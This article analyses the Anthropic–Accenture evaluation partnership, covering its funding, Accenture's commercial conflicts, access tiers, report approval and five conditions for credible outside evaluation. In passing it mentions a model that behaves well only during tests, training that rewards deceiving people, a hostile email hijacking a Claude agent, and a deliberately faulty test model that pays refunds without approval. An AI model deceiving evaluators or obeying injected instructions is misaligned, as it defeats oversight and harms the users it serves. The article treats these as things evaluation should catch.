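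Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The announced terms don't require Anthropic to delay a release if Faculty finds a problem.

### Where the money goes

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* describes this as an interim arrangement until government or pooled funding exists. The announcement gives no figure for the fee.

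Separately, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. These amounts are each company's own expected spending, which could go on hiring, training, software or computing time, and do not add up to a $2 billion fee.

The companies also describe the purpose differently. Anthropic's $1 billion is for "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture's press release says the money is for "AI safety", which could include projects unrelated to evaluating Claude. Both companies say only that they "expect" to invest, and Accenture's release includes the usual legal warning that such statements aren't guarantees.

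The two companies' totals could include some of the same money. If Anthropic paid Accenture $100 million and Accenture spent it on evaluators' salaries, Anthropic could count the payment and Accenture could count the salaries. Together they would report $200 million of investment, but evaluators would have received only $100 million. A yearly statement that showed payments between the companies separately would prevent this double counting.

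Even so, the sums are large for such a small field. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, which would pay for 400 evaluators if each costs $500,000 a year, including computing time and overheads. By comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so training new ones may be the most useful thing the partnership could do. The partnership would be much less useful if Accenture mostly hired people away from METR and Apollo.

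### What Accenture could add to a test

Anthropic's main argument for choosing Accenture is that the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. Under an earlier commercial agreement, Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude, including engineers who install it in clients' systems. The two companies were also developing products for banks, insurers, healthcare and government.

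People who do this work could improve all four features that make a test resemble a real job. They know how much unnecessary data a client's agent can usually open, which tools it can use to move money or delete files, and whose approval it needs. They also know how a client's older software tends to fail. Such failures are hard to invent convincingly, and UK AISI's simulated company network had no old systems.

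The refund agent shows why such details matter. When the payment tool times out, a careful agent checks the ledger before trying again. But suppose some shops' accounting software adds payments to the ledger only overnight. The agent there would find no record of the refund and pay the customer twice. An evaluator who had seen only instant ledgers would count the check as good behaviour. A consultant who had installed the agent in 20 shops would probably know to test it with an overnight ledger too.

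Accenture could also help evaluators estimate how often each situation occurs. If a third of its retail clients used overnight ledgers, a test with none would leave out a third of the cases. METR's team can't make these estimates because Anthropic doesn't let it see customer data, while Accenture already works with the customers. But few clients would let a consultant put their records in a test, so Faculty would probably have to copy the general pattern of the records and invent the customers. Accenture also mainly serves large organisations, so its experience may be a poor guide to how a small shop uses an agent.

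Knowledge of workplaces is much less useful for some of the other work Anthropic announced, such as checking whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people or whether a risk report describes the evidence fairly. The partnership depends on Faculty's technical skill for that work. Accenture says that Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI labs and worked on the British health service's Early Warning System during the COVID-19 pandemic. The release doesn't name the labs or cite any published evaluation, and the health service project is weak evidence that Faculty can detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

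The announcement names kinds of work but doesn't specify the tasks, the scoring or the number of runs, so nobody can yet judge whether Accenture's experience makes the tests more realistic. Anthropic promised further details as the work begins. On 15 October, Anthropic listed Accenture among the evaluators it was working with, and Reuters reported that all of its evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage. These accounts date from September and October, so they don't show whether Faculty had published a method or a finding by December.

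### Accenture's stake in Claude

Anthropic (2025) announced the commercial agreement nine months before the evaluation deal. Accenture set up a group dedicated to Claude, with its own teams and sales plans. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which Amodei called the company's "largest ever deployment". The two companies also launched a joint product to help businesses adopt Claude Code and measure the benefits, and agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products. Accenture also promotes Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic, on a web page that offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts".

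In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that Anthropic is paying a major customer to evaluate it. However, being a customer is probably the least worrying of Accenture's ties, because customers want to know about faults in what they buy and can cut their spending. In *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*, Hale (2026) reports that Accenture has since limited employees to $29 of Claude use a month after some spent thousands of dollars.

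Under American rules, a financial auditor may buy an audited company's products as an ordinary consumer, but it may not have a direct business relationship with the company, such as a joint venture. These rules don't cover AI evaluators. If they did, Accenture could probably keep many of its Claude subscriptions, but the joint products and the shared investment would be a serious problem. If Faculty found that a hostile email could take over a Claude agent used in banks, its report could reduce Anthropic's sales and also Accenture's sales of the banking products that the two companies had developed together.

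The evaluation fee is a smaller concern for Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. The fee could matter far more to Faculty. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so he has senior roles both in the business that will evaluate Claude and in the firm that sells it. Accenture could reduce this conflict by having someone with no responsibility for sales approve Faculty's findings.

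Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Claude, since it can sell clients OpenAI's models instead. But a firm that sells several developers' models gains when businesses trust AI agents in general, so it would have more reason to worry about a finding that no company's agent is ready to handle payments than about one that Claude is worse than its rivals.

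On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition in the researchers' letter that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. It's less clear whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own standard, which is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue suggests that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money to survive, but the announcement doesn't say whether it owns Anthropic shares.

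Another possible conflict is that evaluators could end up testing their own work. Accenture says its evaluators will work "alongside Anthropic's internal teams". Faculty's engineers could, for example, help repair a filter and then test it a month later. Anthropic could avoid this by having a different evaluator test any safeguard that Faculty helped to build.

### Who approves Accenture's reports

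Anthropic said in October that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators. This probably covers Accenture, whose role Anthropic had announced weeks earlier. But Faculty may already have tested Claude in its work for unnamed AI labs, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether that would make it an existing evaluator.

Only the lowest of the three access tiers requires approval to publish, so knowing Accenture's tier would help to establish whether it needs approval. Infobae reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, and Reuters reports that Anthropic's other partnerships come with more limited access and publication rights. This puts Accenture in one of the two lower tiers, if Anthropic has assigned it one, but neither outlet specifies which.

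Anthropic's October post originally placed another evaluator, SecureBio, in the lowest tier, but the company later deleted that detail, according to a correction in Soni's Reuters story, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*. The deletion doesn't show that SecureBio's terms changed, but it means SecureBio's case is no longer a reliable guide to how Anthropic treats evaluators below the top tier.

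The access reported in October was also narrower than the September announcement had suggested. In that announcement, Accenture was part of a plan to give outsiders access comparable to an employee's. A month later, METR had such access but Accenture didn't. Anthropic may be expanding access in stages, as it says it might do for SecureBio. Still, anyone who read only the September announcement would probably overestimate how much Accenture can see.

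### The five conditions

As of mid-October 2026, no public evidence clearly showed that any of the five conditions for a useful outside report had been met. A protocol or report published later could change this.

| Condition | Public record to mid-October 2026 | What the companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A definite claim | Unmet | The claims Faculty will test and the model versions they cover |
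| A test able to refute it | Unknown | The test plan, with results for an agent that breaks the rule on purpose |
| Access to the evidence | Unknown | Accenture's tier and what its team can and can't see |
| Freedom to report | Unknown | The contract terms on approval, redaction, delay and renewal |
| Readers able to tell that the other four hold | Unmet | All of the above, in every report |

The partnership doesn't meet the condition of a definite claim, because "alignment assessment" names an activity, and no result could show an activity to be false. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets out four claims that evidence could refute. Anthropic already has rules that Faculty could turn into claims of this kind. Since August, for example, it has required outside testers to use environments with no internet access. Faculty could try to open a public website from each of these environments.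 If any page loaded, that would show that Anthropic wasn't enforcing its rule.

Without a protocol, it is unknown whether Faculty's tests could reveal a false claim. Anthropic could find out by giving Faculty an agent with a known fault. For example, it could train a copy of Claude to pay refunds without approval whenever a manager insists, then mix it with normal copies without telling Faculty which is which. If the faulty copy passed Faculty's tests, a clean result for the real product would be weak evidence that the claims about it are true. Anthropic could publish the outcome without revealing much about how it trains its models.

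The released model and a complete log of its actions may be enough for Faculty to test how Claude handles refunds, but not to assess its alignment. Accenture's tier would therefore be only a rough guide to what Faculty can verify. A list of excluded records would be more informative, especially if it covered the private chats and incident reports that METR's team can use.

Neither company has made the terms of Accenture's contract public, so outsiders don't know how freely Faculty can report its findings. If Anthropic can withhold approval, they couldn't distinguish a report it had blocked from one that Faculty never finished. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results don't appear. Faculty could announce each assessment at the start, with its question and expected publication date. This wouldn't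 force Anthropic to approve an unwelcome report, but outsiders could see that one was missing. The contract's length and renewal terms also matter.

Readers can't tell whether the other conditions hold while the test plan, the access and the publication terms remain private. A page at the front of each report could fix this without Anthropic publishing the whole contract. It could list what Faculty tested, what it couldn't see, what Anthropic removed, how much Anthropic paid and which products the two companies sell together.

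Accenture's commercial ties matter less when other people can check its evidence. If Faculty published the payment ledgers from a refund test, for example, readers could check the result themselves. But if Faculty reported that training gave Claude no reason to deceive anyone, and Anthropic redacted the evidence, readers would have to take the word of a firm that sells Claude. Accenture would do well to start with workplace tests of released models, because its experience is most useful there and readers don't have to take as much on trust.
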